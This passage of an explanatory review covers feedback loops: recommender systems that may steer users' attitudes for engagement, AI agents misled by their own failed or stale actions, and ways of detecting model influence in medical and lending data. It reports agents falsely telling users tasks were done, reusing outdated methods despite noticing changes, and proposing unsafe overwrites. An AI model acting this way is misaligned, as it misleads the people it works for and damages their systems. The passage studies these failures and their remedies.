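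This is a form of steering. *When Predictions Shape Reality* warns that companies with enough influence over people's behaviour could use predictions to steer them towards more profitable outcomes. The X experiment shows that a feed can change people's attitudes, and those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on using X. But the experiment doesn't show that the change in attitudes caused the extra use, or that X's system had learned to produce it.

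One remedy is to reward the system only for a user's immediate response. In the example, the system would then have no incentive to accept two weeks of lower viewing. But the incentive returns if the company tests several versions of the system and keeps the one with the most viewing after two months. Rewarding only immediate responses also rules out some good changes, such as introducing a listener to music that takes time to enjoy.

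Another remedy is to rank content by something other than engagement. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* describes an experiment in which alternative ranking methods helped people form more accurate and less polarised beliefs. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study on X in which moving posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down the feed changed how users felt about the other party. But Liu and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. These studies tested the effects of different content, not whether a system trained for long-term reward would stop trying to change its users. Platforms may also be reluctant to give up engagement-based ranking because it is profitable.

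Correcting exposure bias doesn't remove the incentive to change users either. Random exploration and weighting can give a platform a more accurate estimate of how users respond to each kind of content. If the system's goal is still to maximise later viewing, that estimate could make it better at changing users.

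## What goes wrong when an AI agent has already changed its environment?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as commands that edit files or update a database. Each action can change what the agent reads seconds later, whereas a recommender system changes its own data gradually, through the people who use it. Late in a long task, much of the agent's input therefore comes from its own earlier interventions.

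Suppose a web service keeps timing out when it tries to connect to its database. Its configuration file sets the timeout to five seconds, and an agent runs a command to replace "timeout = 5" with "timeout = 30". But the file has a colon where the agent expected an equals sign, so the command changes nothing and finishes without an error message. The agent restarts the service and sees the same timeout error. It concludes that the database doesn't respond even within 30 seconds, and starts changing the firewall settings, which were fine.

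The error message is accurate, but its meaning depends on whether the edit raised the time limit from five seconds to 30. Suppose there was at first a 70% chance that the database was slow and a 30% chance that the firewall was blocking it. A blocked connection always causes the error, and so does a slow database with a five-second limit. With a 30-second limit, a slow database causes it only 5% of the time. If the edit worked, seeing the error again raises the chance of a blocked connection from 30% to 90%. If the edit failed, the chance stays at 30%, because the error was certain either way. If one edit in ten fails silently, the error also raises the chance that this edit failed from 10% to 25%, so the file is well worth checking.

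Many of the medical models in earlier sections had no record of earlier interventions. This agent has one, but it records what the agent tried to do, which may differ from what happened. Hospital records have a similar gap when they list drugs that a pharmacy dispensed but the patient never took.

### What an agent reads at each step

A program called a harness runs the agent. It sends the model a text called the context, carries out the tool calls in the model's reply, and adds the results to the context for the next step. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this context from the environment, which includes files, running programs and data held by outside services. The agent learns about the environment only by calling a tool, so most of its context describes the past.

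| What the agent reads | How its own actions can make this misleading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | They describe the environment before the agent changed it | After a successful edit, the user's request would still mention a five-second limit |
| Its earlier actions | Some of them failed | The edit command looks like a completed edit |
| Tool results | Later actions may have changed what they describe | An old printout shows the firewall settings before the agent changed them |
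| Stored memory | The agent wrote it and may have been wrong | A note gives the limit as 30 seconds |
| Current files and databases | They contain the agent's own mistakes | The new firewall settings cause errors of their own |

Stale state is information that an agent still relies on after the environment has changed. The old firewall printout is stale. The note about the 30-second limit was never true, but it misleads the agent in the same way.

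### Copying earlier mistakes

An agent's context fills with its own output, and mistakes in that output can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

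Models also do worse as their context gets longer. To separate this effect from that of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. They marked an answer correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Larger models handled long contexts better than smaller ones, and with an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect. But even their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a string of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

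Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so it may be a smaller problem for agents that reason before each action. The researchers also examined records of failed agent runs on three benchmarks that were more realistic, and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They identified these failures from descriptions of repeated mistakes, which can have other causes.

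One remedy is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the context. Gemma3 12B went longer without mistakes as the window got smaller. This works for a running total because the latest total is all the model needs from the past. In the configuration example, a short window would remove the failed attempts, but it might also remove the only record of which firewall settings the agent had changed.

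Telling models to recheck their total on every turn was less successful. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then dropped sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes.

### Ignoring the result of an action

An agent can also receive a correct observation and fail to use it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In one example, an agent sees a knife on a table and then decides it still needs to find a knife.

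The researchers collected 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. They added a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact to the agent's history, such as whether a key was in a box. A language model gives every possible next word a score, so they could measure which answer it favoured:

preference for "yes" = (score for "yes" − score for "no" with the history) − (score for "yes" − score for "no" without it)

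The subtraction removes any tendency to answer "yes" to that question regardless of the history. Before the action, the agents had little preference on average. After choosing the action but before seeing its result, they strongly favoured the wrong answer. The result moved them slightly towards the right answer, but on average they still favoured the wrong one. The researchers call this belief inertia.

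In the configuration example, the agent might favour the answer "yes, the limit is 30 seconds" as soon as it issues the edit command, and still favour it after a printout shows that the limit is five. The 100 cases can't be used to estimate how common this is, because the researchers chose cases where the failure occurred. When they added a correct description of the environment to the history, the agents favoured the right answers and completed more tasks. This suggests that the agents could do the tasks once they had the facts right, although the description may also have contained useful information beyond the observation they had ignored.

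### Trusting another agent's outdated conclusion

An agent may hand part of its work to a second agent, often by passing on its whole context. If that context includes a conclusion the first agent has since corrected, the second agent may use the old version. Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested this with adding and counting tasks in *The Delegation Danger Band*. The second agent always received enough evidence to work out the answer. In some tests it also received the first agent's current conclusion, either alone or with up to 32 copies of an outdated one.

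| Accuracy | Evidence only | With current conclusion | With current conclusion and 32 outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The 1.7B model did worse when it inherited everything than when it started afresh. The smallest model was also misled, but the outdated copies hurt it about as much as the current conclusion helped it. Hu and Ramachandran describe a "danger band" of middling ability, though this may be specific to Qwen3, since the smallest model was harmed too in a similar test with Llama models.

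Giving a model thirty-two copies of the same wrong conclusion is an artificial test. But when a 1.7B model wrote the notes and passed them to another instance of itself, one copy of the outdated note was enough to do harm. The 4B and 8B models showed no significant harm in that test.

The larger models' resistance depended on also having the current conclusion. When the researchers removed it and left only the evidence and the outdated conclusion, the four smaller Qwen3 models chose the outdated answer between 69% and 97% of the time, with the 8B model at 94%. This setup is closer to the configuration example, where nobody has noticed the failed edit, so there is no corrected note to pass on.

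Passing on only the current conclusion was the best remedy. Averaged over the four smaller models, accuracy was 95%, compared with 74% for passing on everything and 72% for passing on only the evidence. The 95% is an upper limit, because the researchers knew which conclusion was current and a real agent might choose the wrong one. The gain was much smaller for the 4B and 8B models, at two to three percentage points.

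### Reusing a method that no longer works

Even an action that succeeded can mislead an agent later if someone has since changed the environment. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and email services, each with two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's participant field was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. After an agent successfully completed one task, the researchers switched versions without telling it and gave it a second task of the same kind.

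As with the failed edit, nothing indicated a problem. The service accepted requests in the old format, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants. Xu and colleagues cite a test in which four of five live services also ignored an unknown field without reporting an error.

| Where the agent could learn of the change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
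| New field or value, listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| New field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| New meaning of a number, explained only in the documentation | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| New meaning of a number, explained nowhere | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The percentages are success rates on the second task. Experience helped when the documentation was incomplete, because agents without experience had to guess details such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. After a change, the same experience made agents less successful than those with none. More outdated experience lowered success further, in one comparison from 46% after one outdated task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

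Once agents had experience, they searched the documentation before making a change in at most 6% of runs, whether or not that experience was still valid. In one run, a GLM-5.3-Flash agent noticed that the current definition no longer listed a field but used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." When the documentation was complete, the agent told the user that the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs.

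The six models differed widely. In tests with complete documentation and detailed tool definitions, which covered new fields, new values and new meanings of numbers, MiniMax-M3 succeeded in 5% of runs with outdated experience. Qwen3.8-Flash succeeded in every such run because it read back what the service had stored after each change and corrected its mistakes. The others included Muse-Glimmer-30B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling. None of the six is a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so those models may behave differently.

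### How memory brings errors back

Many agents keep notes from one task to the next, which can preserve a mistake long after the conversation that produced it. When Xu and colleagues had agents write a memory file after the first task, 60–73% of the files recorded the old field or value. Outdated experience lowered success by 27 percentage points when it was carried over in a memory file, compared with 53 when the earlier task was still in the conversation.

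*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an error could survive after someone deletes the note. Suppose the agent with the failed edit writes a rule that raising the limit doesn't fix timeout errors and that it should check the firewall instead. On its next task, it follows the rule and changes the firewall first, and those changes go into the task's log. Even if someone deletes the original rule, the log remains, and the agent may write the same rule again when it later draws lessons from its logs. This feedback loop changes the stored data without changing the model.

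The researchers tested several kinds of memory on three benchmarks with three openly available models (Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B). After ten rounds of building up memory, agents that stored only raw records of their earlier runs succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average. Agents that stored rules and summaries instead succeeded on 49.0%, and agents that stored these along with the raw records succeeded on 49.3%.

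The researchers' alternative keeps the raw records, writes guidance for a task only when past results suggest it will help, and deletes the guidance afterwards. It succeeded on 59.9% of tasks and needed the fewest model calls on average. Choosing when to write guidance may explain some of this gain, but another comparison varied only whether the agent kept or deleted the guidance. With Llama-4-Scout, the agent succeeded on 26.7% of household tasks when it kept the guidance and 54.7% when it deleted it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller, 92.7% against 96.0%.

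These results support temporary guidance, but they don't prove that errors return in the way the researchers describe. The direct evidence is an association between faulty rules and later ones. Raw records can also carry an error forward, since they include whatever the agent did under a bad rule.

### Reading the state again

The simplest remedy for the failed edit has four steps:

1. The agent reads the current setting before changing it.
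2. It makes the edit.
3. It reads the setting again and compares it with the intended value.
4. If they differ, it corrects the edit before interpreting any later error.

Xu and colleagues tested the last two steps by telling agents to read back the stored result and correct any mismatch before reporting the task done. They compared this instruction with other additions to the second task, using agents that had outdated experience and complete documentation.

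| Added to the second task | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 4.0 |
| A notice that the service has changed | 50% | 3.9 |
| A standing instruction to read the documentation first | 29% | 4.0 |
| The current documentation, next to the user's request | 99% | 2.9 |
| An instruction to read back and correct the result | 91% | 6.5 |

Reading back the result took more calls per task but fewer per success, about 7.1 compared with 8.7 when the researchers added nothing. When the documentation was incomplete, reading back the result raised success from 23% to 69%, though it took 10.6 calls per task. Telling agents to read the incomplete documentation raised success only to 25%, because the documentation didn't contain the answer.

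Whether agents followed an instruction depended heavily on its position. They followed the standing instruction to read the documentation in 98% of first tasks but only 4% of second ones. When the same instruction appeared next to the second request, every agent followed it and the success rate rose to 99%.

A service can also return the stored record after each change without being asked. When it did, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks instead of 45%, and made an average of 4.6 model calls. But reading the state is not always enough. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record showing the mistake and did nothing about it, much like the agent that ignored the knife.

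In the method that Wang, Leong and colleagues propose, the agent writes down after each action what it had expected, compares this with what it observed, and updates a written summary of the environment. With this method, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 4 to 8 percentage points on household and science tasks when it otherwise acted without reasoning, but at most about 3 when it already reasoned before each action. Small Qwen models, with 1.7 or 3 billion parameters, gained 1.5 to 32 points after training with the method. The agent has to write extra text at every step. It also writes its expectation with the observation already in its context, so the expectation may not be an independent prediction.

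### Repairing stored records

Checking a file corrects the agent's current plan, but a wrong note in its memory can mislead it again tomorrow. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, developed a system that repairs the note as well. In one of their examples, an agent's memory wrongly records that a shared branch of a code project is unprotected, so the agent proposes to overwrite the branch's history. StateWise then works as follows:

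1. It changes or removes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the agent was relying on that record.
2. It checks whether the record is still correct by inspecting the project without changing it, or by asking the developer if the record concerns the developer's wishes.
3. It writes the correction to memory and keeps the old value as history.
4. The agent makes a new plan, and a separate check decides whether it can go ahead.

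The main test used 150 coding tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model than those in the delegation tests. Changing a single record from right to wrong still cut the agent's success rate from 80.7% to 38.7%, and the agent took an unsafe action in 42.7% of tasks. Deleting the record reduced unsafe actions to 9.3%, but success rose only to 45.3% because the agent then lacked information it needed.

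With StateWise, the agent succeeded 93.3% of the time and took no unsafe actions. Repairing the faulty record can't explain all of this, since the agent succeeded less often when its memory was correct from the start. The additional checks and questions to the developer probably helped too. The researchers simulated the developer's answers and put only one faulty record in each task, so real projects may be harder. StateWise also needs extra planning runs to find the faulty record.

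The repairs lasted from one task to the next. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers cleared everything except the agent's memory between tasks. Agents with StateWise completed 92.7% of the later tasks, while agents that kept the wrong record completed 1.0%.

A general reminder was much less effective than StateWise. On a second set of 150 tasks, the researchers told the agent to inspect the project and refresh its information, but let it decide what to inspect and when. The agent followed this reminder in 105 tasks and succeeded in 42.0% of all 150, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. In a small test with 20 tasks and four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, success with StateWise ranged from 80.0% to 94.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so these figures may not describe their latest agents.

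### Restoring the agent and its environment together

By the time the agent discovers the failed edit, it may have changed a dozen firewall settings. Correcting the configuration file won't undo those changes, and the agent may not remember all of them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state that the agent can return to.

The harness needs to restore both the environment and the agent's context. If it restores only the files, the context still describes firewall changes that no longer exist. If it restores only the context, the firewall changes remain but the agent has no record of making them.

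*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the files and the agent's context before each of the agent's decisions. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores both to that checkpoint and adds the note. In the configuration example, the agent could return to before the edit with a note that the command had matched nothing.

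The researchers tested this on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and then removed one part at a time.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No return to checkpoints | 62.2% |
| Full system | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not restored | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never going back. Restarting each failed task with notes from earlier attempts achieved 78.0%, but restarting also discards good work. In one task, agents had to repair a software library and keep six deliberately damaged test files intact. An agent that carried on without going back repaired the library but overwrote the files and could not recreate them exactly. An agent that restarted recovered the files but lost the repairs. With AgentRewind, an agent that had made the same mistake went back to just before it, kept the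 repairs and finished the task.

The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an established set of command-line tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The researchers set no limit on time, steps or text, so the results don't show how well the system would work under such limits. In the main test, an automatic checker also showed the agent which requirement it had failed. An agent whose edit fails silently may get no such warning and never detect that it should go back.

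AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, also covers running programs and some outside services. Before the agent changes a database, for instance, Planarian saves the old values. To return to an earlier state, it restores the local files and programs and reverses the database changes, starting with the most recent. Planarian added only 1–3% to completion time on system and database administration tasks.

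Unlike AgentRewind, Planarian keeps the agent's context and adds a description of the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts. This preserves more of what the agent learned, but also leaves outdated statements in its context. GPT-5.4 did much worse when AgentRewind kept the old context, but this may not apply to Planarian, because the two systems give the agent different information after restoring an earlier state.

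Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a colleague updated a database entry after the agent did, restoring the old value could erase the colleague's work. Some actions can't be undone. Planarian blocks requests to outside services when it can't undo them, so an agent presumably couldn't send an email through it.

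## How can a system detect that an earlier intervention altered its data?

An agent that suspects a failed edit can read the file again. A model that interprets a scan has no access to the patient's condition before an operation, so it needs other evidence that the operation took place. The easiest source is a record, if somebody made one and the system can read it.

### Looking up the history

Medical records leave out some operations and misdescribe others. *Identifying Information Gaps in Electronic Health Records by Using Natural Language Processing* (Moon, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) compared two sources on whether 3,870 women had had their womb or ovaries removed: the Mayo Clinic's electronic records, and a fuller history that reviewers had compiled from many health care providers in the same Minnesota county. Reviewers who saw only the Mayo Clinic's records were right about 446 of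 a sample of 530 women (84%). In 59 of their 84 mistakes, they missed a surgery that had taken place.

Among the other 3,340 women, 6% had missing or partial information, usually in the Mayo Clinic's record but sometimes in the fuller history. Another 4.3% had inconsistent or inaccurate entries, such as the wrong side of the body or "hysterectomy" (removal of the womb) in place of "hysteroscopy" (an examination of it). The researchers excluded 260 women with nothing in the clinic's electronic record, so the gaps in everyday use are probably larger.

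A system can easily miss old operations if it reads only recent notes. With just the latest year of notes, the researchers' text-reading software scored 17% as high at identifying surgery as it did with all the notes. It needed 14 years of notes to reach 90%.

A blank entry is better evidence that a patient has had no operation when the operation is rare. In a test group of 265 women, four in five of whom had had surgery, the software reported no surgery for about 65, and about 17 of those (26%) had had an operation. If the software missed the same share of operations in a population where only one woman in ten had had one, fewer than 1% of its "no surgery" results would be wrong. A blank is therefore fairly reassuring in the general population, but much less so in a clinic that mostly sees people after surgery.

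Scan files also contain metadata in a standard format called DICOM. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* (Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1.2 million head scans from Scottish hospitals. The body-part field was empty in 54% of MRI series and 41% of CT series. The field for the procedure performed was empty in 4% of MRI series but 79% of CT series. These fields describe how staff took the scan, so even complete ones wouldn't reveal most earlier operations.

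Software can check some metadata against the image itself. For example, the classifier in *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification* identified the body part in X-rays from an outside hospital with 98.5% accuracy. Such checks are worthwhile because metadata fields can be wrong even when they are filled in. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that one field gave the direction of the X-ray in only 56.5% of cases, and that 2.9% of those entries would have labelled a side view as a frontal one.

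A system can also check the doctor's scan request for mention of an earlier intervention. *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* gave 53% of inpatient requests a D grade, which indicates significant gaps. Requests to check chest drains or catheters were more likely to be incomplete, perhaps because their purpose seemed obvious. A model that relied on the request to learn about a drain would therefore tend to lack that information when it mattered.

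Hospitals can use software to fill some of these gaps. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, algorithms inferred unrecorded heart, lung and blood diseases from the rest of a patient's record and suggested adding them. Clinicians accepted 22% of 288,832 suggestions and recorded 4.6 times as many diagnoses as clinicians without the software. Measures of care quality did not change significantly. The trial covered diseases, but the same approach might identify some unrecorded interventions, such as a transplant when a patient has a prescription for anti-rejection drugs.

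An AI agent's action log can list everything the agent attempted, but it may not show which attempts failed, and it omits changes that others made.

### Finding traces in the data

When an intervention wasn't recorded, software can look for traces of it in the data. Metal implants are the easiest to detect. *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty* describes a 2020 model that detected knee replacements with an AUC of 1. Another model identified 12 designs of hip and knee implant with 98.9% accuracy, compared with a median of 76.1% for five specialists. Identifying the design is useful even when the operation is known, because surgeons often need to know which implant a patient has before they replace it. According to *Current Concepts in Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Arthroplasty*, they struggle to identify it beforehand in about 10% of cases.

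General-purpose models are much less dependable at finding thin tubes. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find four kinds of tube or catheter on 4,813 chest X-rays. Agreement between the models ranged from barely above chance to fair, depending on the device. On a sample of 377 images, two radiologists outscored the models in all 42 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 33. The models' errors were concentrated in images with several devices, which probably came from the most heavily treated patients. Larger or newer models may do better. Specialised detectors can also fail, as the conflicting automatic labels for chest drains showed.

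Scars are harder to recognise than implants because they have no standard shape and can resemble disease. Comparing the scan with an earlier one often helps. If both kidneys appear on the first scan and only one on the second, surgery is the most likely explanation. The comparison can't reveal an operation done before both scans, but it can show that a suspicious area has stayed the same for years, as a harmless scar would. It also can't always show why something changed, which is the difficulty with glioblastoma.

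The earlier scan has to be available, and the person or system reading the new one has to know about it. *Incomplete Radiology Requests Are the Norm*, an audit of a Moroccan hospital, found that 65% of requests did not mention previous imaging.

### Flagging unusual data

A detector built to find drains will miss a pacemaker. General detectors are designed to flag any input that differs from the training data, even if nobody specified the difference in advance. Many can work with an existing model, using either its confidence or the distance between the new case and earlier ones.

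A confidence score usually starts from the numbers a model assigns to each possible answer. If a model gives "bleeding" a score of 4 and "no bleeding" a score of 0, the standard formula turns these into a confidence of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or 98%. The detector flags cases with low confidence. But the formula only measures how far one answer is ahead of the other, so the confidence can be high even when the image is unlike any in the model's training data.

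A distance score compares the model's internal features for the new case with their usual values. In a simple version with two unrelated features:

distance = √[((x₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂) / σ₂)²]

Here x₁ and x₂ are the features of the new case, μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages in the training data, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations.

Suppose a bleeding detector represents each scan by the size and brightness of its brightest area. In training scans with bleeding, size averages 20 millilitres with a standard deviation of 8, and brightness averages 65 with a standard deviation of 10. A new patient's surgical packing measures 24 millilitres and has a brightness of 70. Both features are half a standard deviation above average, so the scan's combined distance from the average is only 0.7. If the features follow bell curves, a threshold of 2.45 would flag 5% of ordinary scans with bleeding.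 That threshold would flag a metal plate with a brightness of 3,000 but not the packing.

The model mistakes packing for blood because the two have similar features, and the distance score misses the packing for the same reason. General detectors are therefore weakest on the alterations most likely to cause the model to make errors. They will also miss an alteration that was common in training. If most pneumothorax images in the training data show a drain, the detector will not flag a drain in a new image as unusual.

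Most of the scans a detector flags may have nothing to do with surgery. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans are postoperative, and the detector flags 40% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 20 postoperative scans and about 48 others, perhaps because the patient moved or the hospital bought a new scanner.

*OpenMIBOOD* (2025) compared 24 general detectors on 14 medical datasets, covering tissue samples, endoscopy and brain MRI. It found that the detectors were weak at detecting certain kinds of shift, and that a detector chosen because it works well on everyday photographs is likely to perform poorly on medical images. This is a reason to test any detector on postoperative scans from the hospital that will use it.

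Another approach is to compare the answers of several models. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes a system that compares a commercial tool's answer on brain bleeding with those of five independently built models. Disagreement warns the radiologist that the tool's answer may be unreliable. The system doesn't need access to the tool's internal workings. But if all six models were trained on scans without surgical packing, they may all mistake it for blood, and their agreement would wrongly reassure the radiologist.

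### Why a drop in performance is ambiguous

These methods examine one case at a time. To detect a change across many cases, hospitals can compare data from before and after a model's deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests for changes in the patients and in the model's performance. Testing performance requires the true outcomes, which may arrive late or never. The paper also cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

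Even a test that perfectly detects a drop in performance doesn't identify what caused it. Suppose two hospitals use a model that predicts which patients will need readmission. Before deployment, its positive predictive value (PPV) was 40% at both.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who would return without extra help | 40 | 20 |
| Readmissions that extra help prevents | 20 | 0 |
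| Recorded readmissions | 20 | 20 |
| Recorded PPV | 20% | 20% |

In hospital A, the model still identifies high-risk patients as well as it did before, and staff have halved readmissions. In hospital B, the model has become less accurate and no patients have benefited. Both hospitals have identical outcome records for flagged patients. Switching the model off because its measured accuracy dropped would be sensible in B but harmful in A.

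The missing figure is the number of patients who would have returned without extra help. Most of the designs below estimate that number or something close to it. By contrast, alternating the model's predictions tests whether the model affects which cases arrive.

### Randomly hiding the model's output

The most direct method is to run the model on every patient but show its scores for only a random half. Because the split is random, a difference in outcomes between the halves shows the effect of displaying the scores. Outcomes in the half whose scores are hidden show how well the model predicts when nobody acts on its predictions.

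| PPV, score hidden | PPV, score shown | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | The model still works, but showing the score has no effect |
| 40% | 20% | The model still works, and staff prevent half the readmissions |
| 20% | 20% | The model has decayed or readmissions have become rarer, and showing the score has no effect |
| 20% | 10% | The model has decayed or readmissions have become rarer, but showing the score still helps |

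The method assumes that showing one patient's score doesn't affect another patient's care. As with a holdout set, doctors may apply what they have learned from the scores to patients whose scores they haven't seen, unless the hospital randomises whole clinics. The comparison also shows only what the score adds to usual care, not what would happen without any care.

Some doctors will ignore the scores. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting the effect of offering an AI system separately from its effect on those who use it. For example, offering scores might reduce readmissions by 5 percentage points when doctors open only half of them. Assuming unopened scores have no effect, the reduction is 10 percentage points among patients whose scores are opened.

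A large effect is easier to detect than a small one. About 80 flagged patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop in readmissions from 40% to 20%. Detecting a drop from 20% to 18% would take about 6,000 in each group.

Hiding scores can raise serious ethical problems, because the hospital conceals a warning after the software has already identified a patient as being in danger. In a holdout set for retraining, by contrast, nobody calculates a score. Concealing a warning is hard to defend for septic shock, but easier to defend for an appointment reminder. A hospital could reduce the ethical problem by hiding only borderline scores, but it would then learn nothing about the effect of the others.

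In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a milder form of randomisation. Each patient could receive either of two treatments, but is more likely to receive the one the model recommends. Most patients then get the recommended care, and the hospital can still use the known treatment probabilities to correct its figures.

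### Alternating the predictions

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, go further and replace some of the model's predictions with artificial ones. Their method looks for a particular effect, in which a prediction makes similar cases more or less common. Applied to a lender, it would work as follows:

1. The lender divides applicants into two income bands. It predicts that everyone in one band will repay and everyone in the other will default.
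2. After a fixed number of applicants, it swaps the two predictions, and it continues to swap them at regular intervals.
3. In each period, it measures whether applicants from each band became more common.
4. A statistical test checks whether the changes follow the predictions.

If applications rise in whichever band the lender is currently approving, the predictions are probably attracting them. A recession's effect on applications would be unlikely to reverse each time the lender swapped its predictions.

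In simulations, the method detected effects more often when they were stronger and when the periods between swaps were longer, and less often when the real model handled more of the cases. It raised a false alarm in 0% to 20% of runs with no effect, although the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1%. The method measures only which cases arrive, so it would miss a model that changed what happened to patients without changing which ones arrived.

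The lender has to make predictions it knows may be wrong and use them to approve or reject real applicants. The same approach might be acceptable for choosing which advertisement to display, but it would be indefensible in intensive care.

### Introducing the model in stages

A hospital group can deploy a model at one site first and add the others over several months. At the waiting sites, the model runs but no one sees its scores, so those sites show what would have happened without the deployment. Suppose readmissions among flagged patients drop from 40% to 25% at the first site and from 40% to 38% at the waiting sites. The estimated effect is the 15-point drop minus the 2-point drop, or 13 percentage points.

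That subtraction assumes that, without the model, readmissions would have changed by the same amount at every hospital. If managers start with the hospital that had the worst year, its figures will probably improve even without the model. Choosing the order at random reduces this problem, but chance differences between hospitals can still be large when there are only a few.

*A Bayesian factor analysis model for non-randomised staggered designs* (2025) sets out further assumptions in a study of a programme for finding people with hepatitis C. One site's start must not affect another site's results, a site must keep the programme once it has begun, and sites must not change their behaviour in anticipation of the programme. A hospital that hired extra nurses in preparation for a readmission model would violate the last assumption.

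Staged introduction delays the model at some sites, but every site eventually gets it. This makes it easier to justify ethically than hiding scores, particularly if the group couldn't have trained all its staff at once. But once the last site starts, there are no waiting sites left for comparison, so this method can't show why performance drops two years later.

### Adjusting for recorded treatments

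Hospitals can use records of who received which treatment instead of withholding anything. Suppose a readmission model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom are severely ill. Without a follow-up appointment, 60% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the others would be readmitted, so the model's positive predictive value (PPV) without follow-up is 40%. Doctors arrange follow-up for 40 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the others.

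Among the 50 patients without follow-up, 6 of the 10 severely ill and 8 of the 40 others are readmitted. This 28% readmission rate makes the model appear to have decayed. Inverse probability weighting corrects the rate to 40%. Analysts also use this method to estimate the result of each treatment option.

Feng and colleagues combine such weights with a cumulative sum chart, a tool that factories use to detect faults. As an example without the weights, suppose the hospital wants a PPV of at least 40%. Each flagged patient who returns subtracts 0.6 from a running total, and each who doesn't return adds 0.4. If PPV is 40%, the total stays level on average. If PPV drops to 20%, the total rises by an average of 0.2 per patient, or 20 after 100 patients. The chart raises an alarm when the total has risen by more than a set limit since any earlier date.

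Like prediction under intervention, this correction needs complete records of what influenced treatment, and some untreated patients of every kind. Records that leave out operations probably leave out some of those influences too. Doctors follow a better model more closely, which leaves fewer high-risk patients without follow-up. If doctors arranged follow-up for 49 of the 50 severely ill patients, the correction would count the remaining one as 50 people.

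To avoid extreme weights, Feng and colleagues also tested a chart that checks whether predicted risks are too close to 0% or 100% for any group of patients. It still requires complete records, but doesn't need untreated patients of every kind. They simulated twelve versions of a sudden change after 500 patients. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, this chart consistently detected the change best. Its alarms are harder to interpret, because a small group for whom the model was never accurate can trigger one.

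An unadjusted chart detected the change fastest when risks changed for all patients, but partly because successful follow-up had already lowered the recorded positive predictive value (PPV). In other versions it was among the slowest. Randomising treatment sped up detection if the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed it down if the change affected patients without follow-up, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe.

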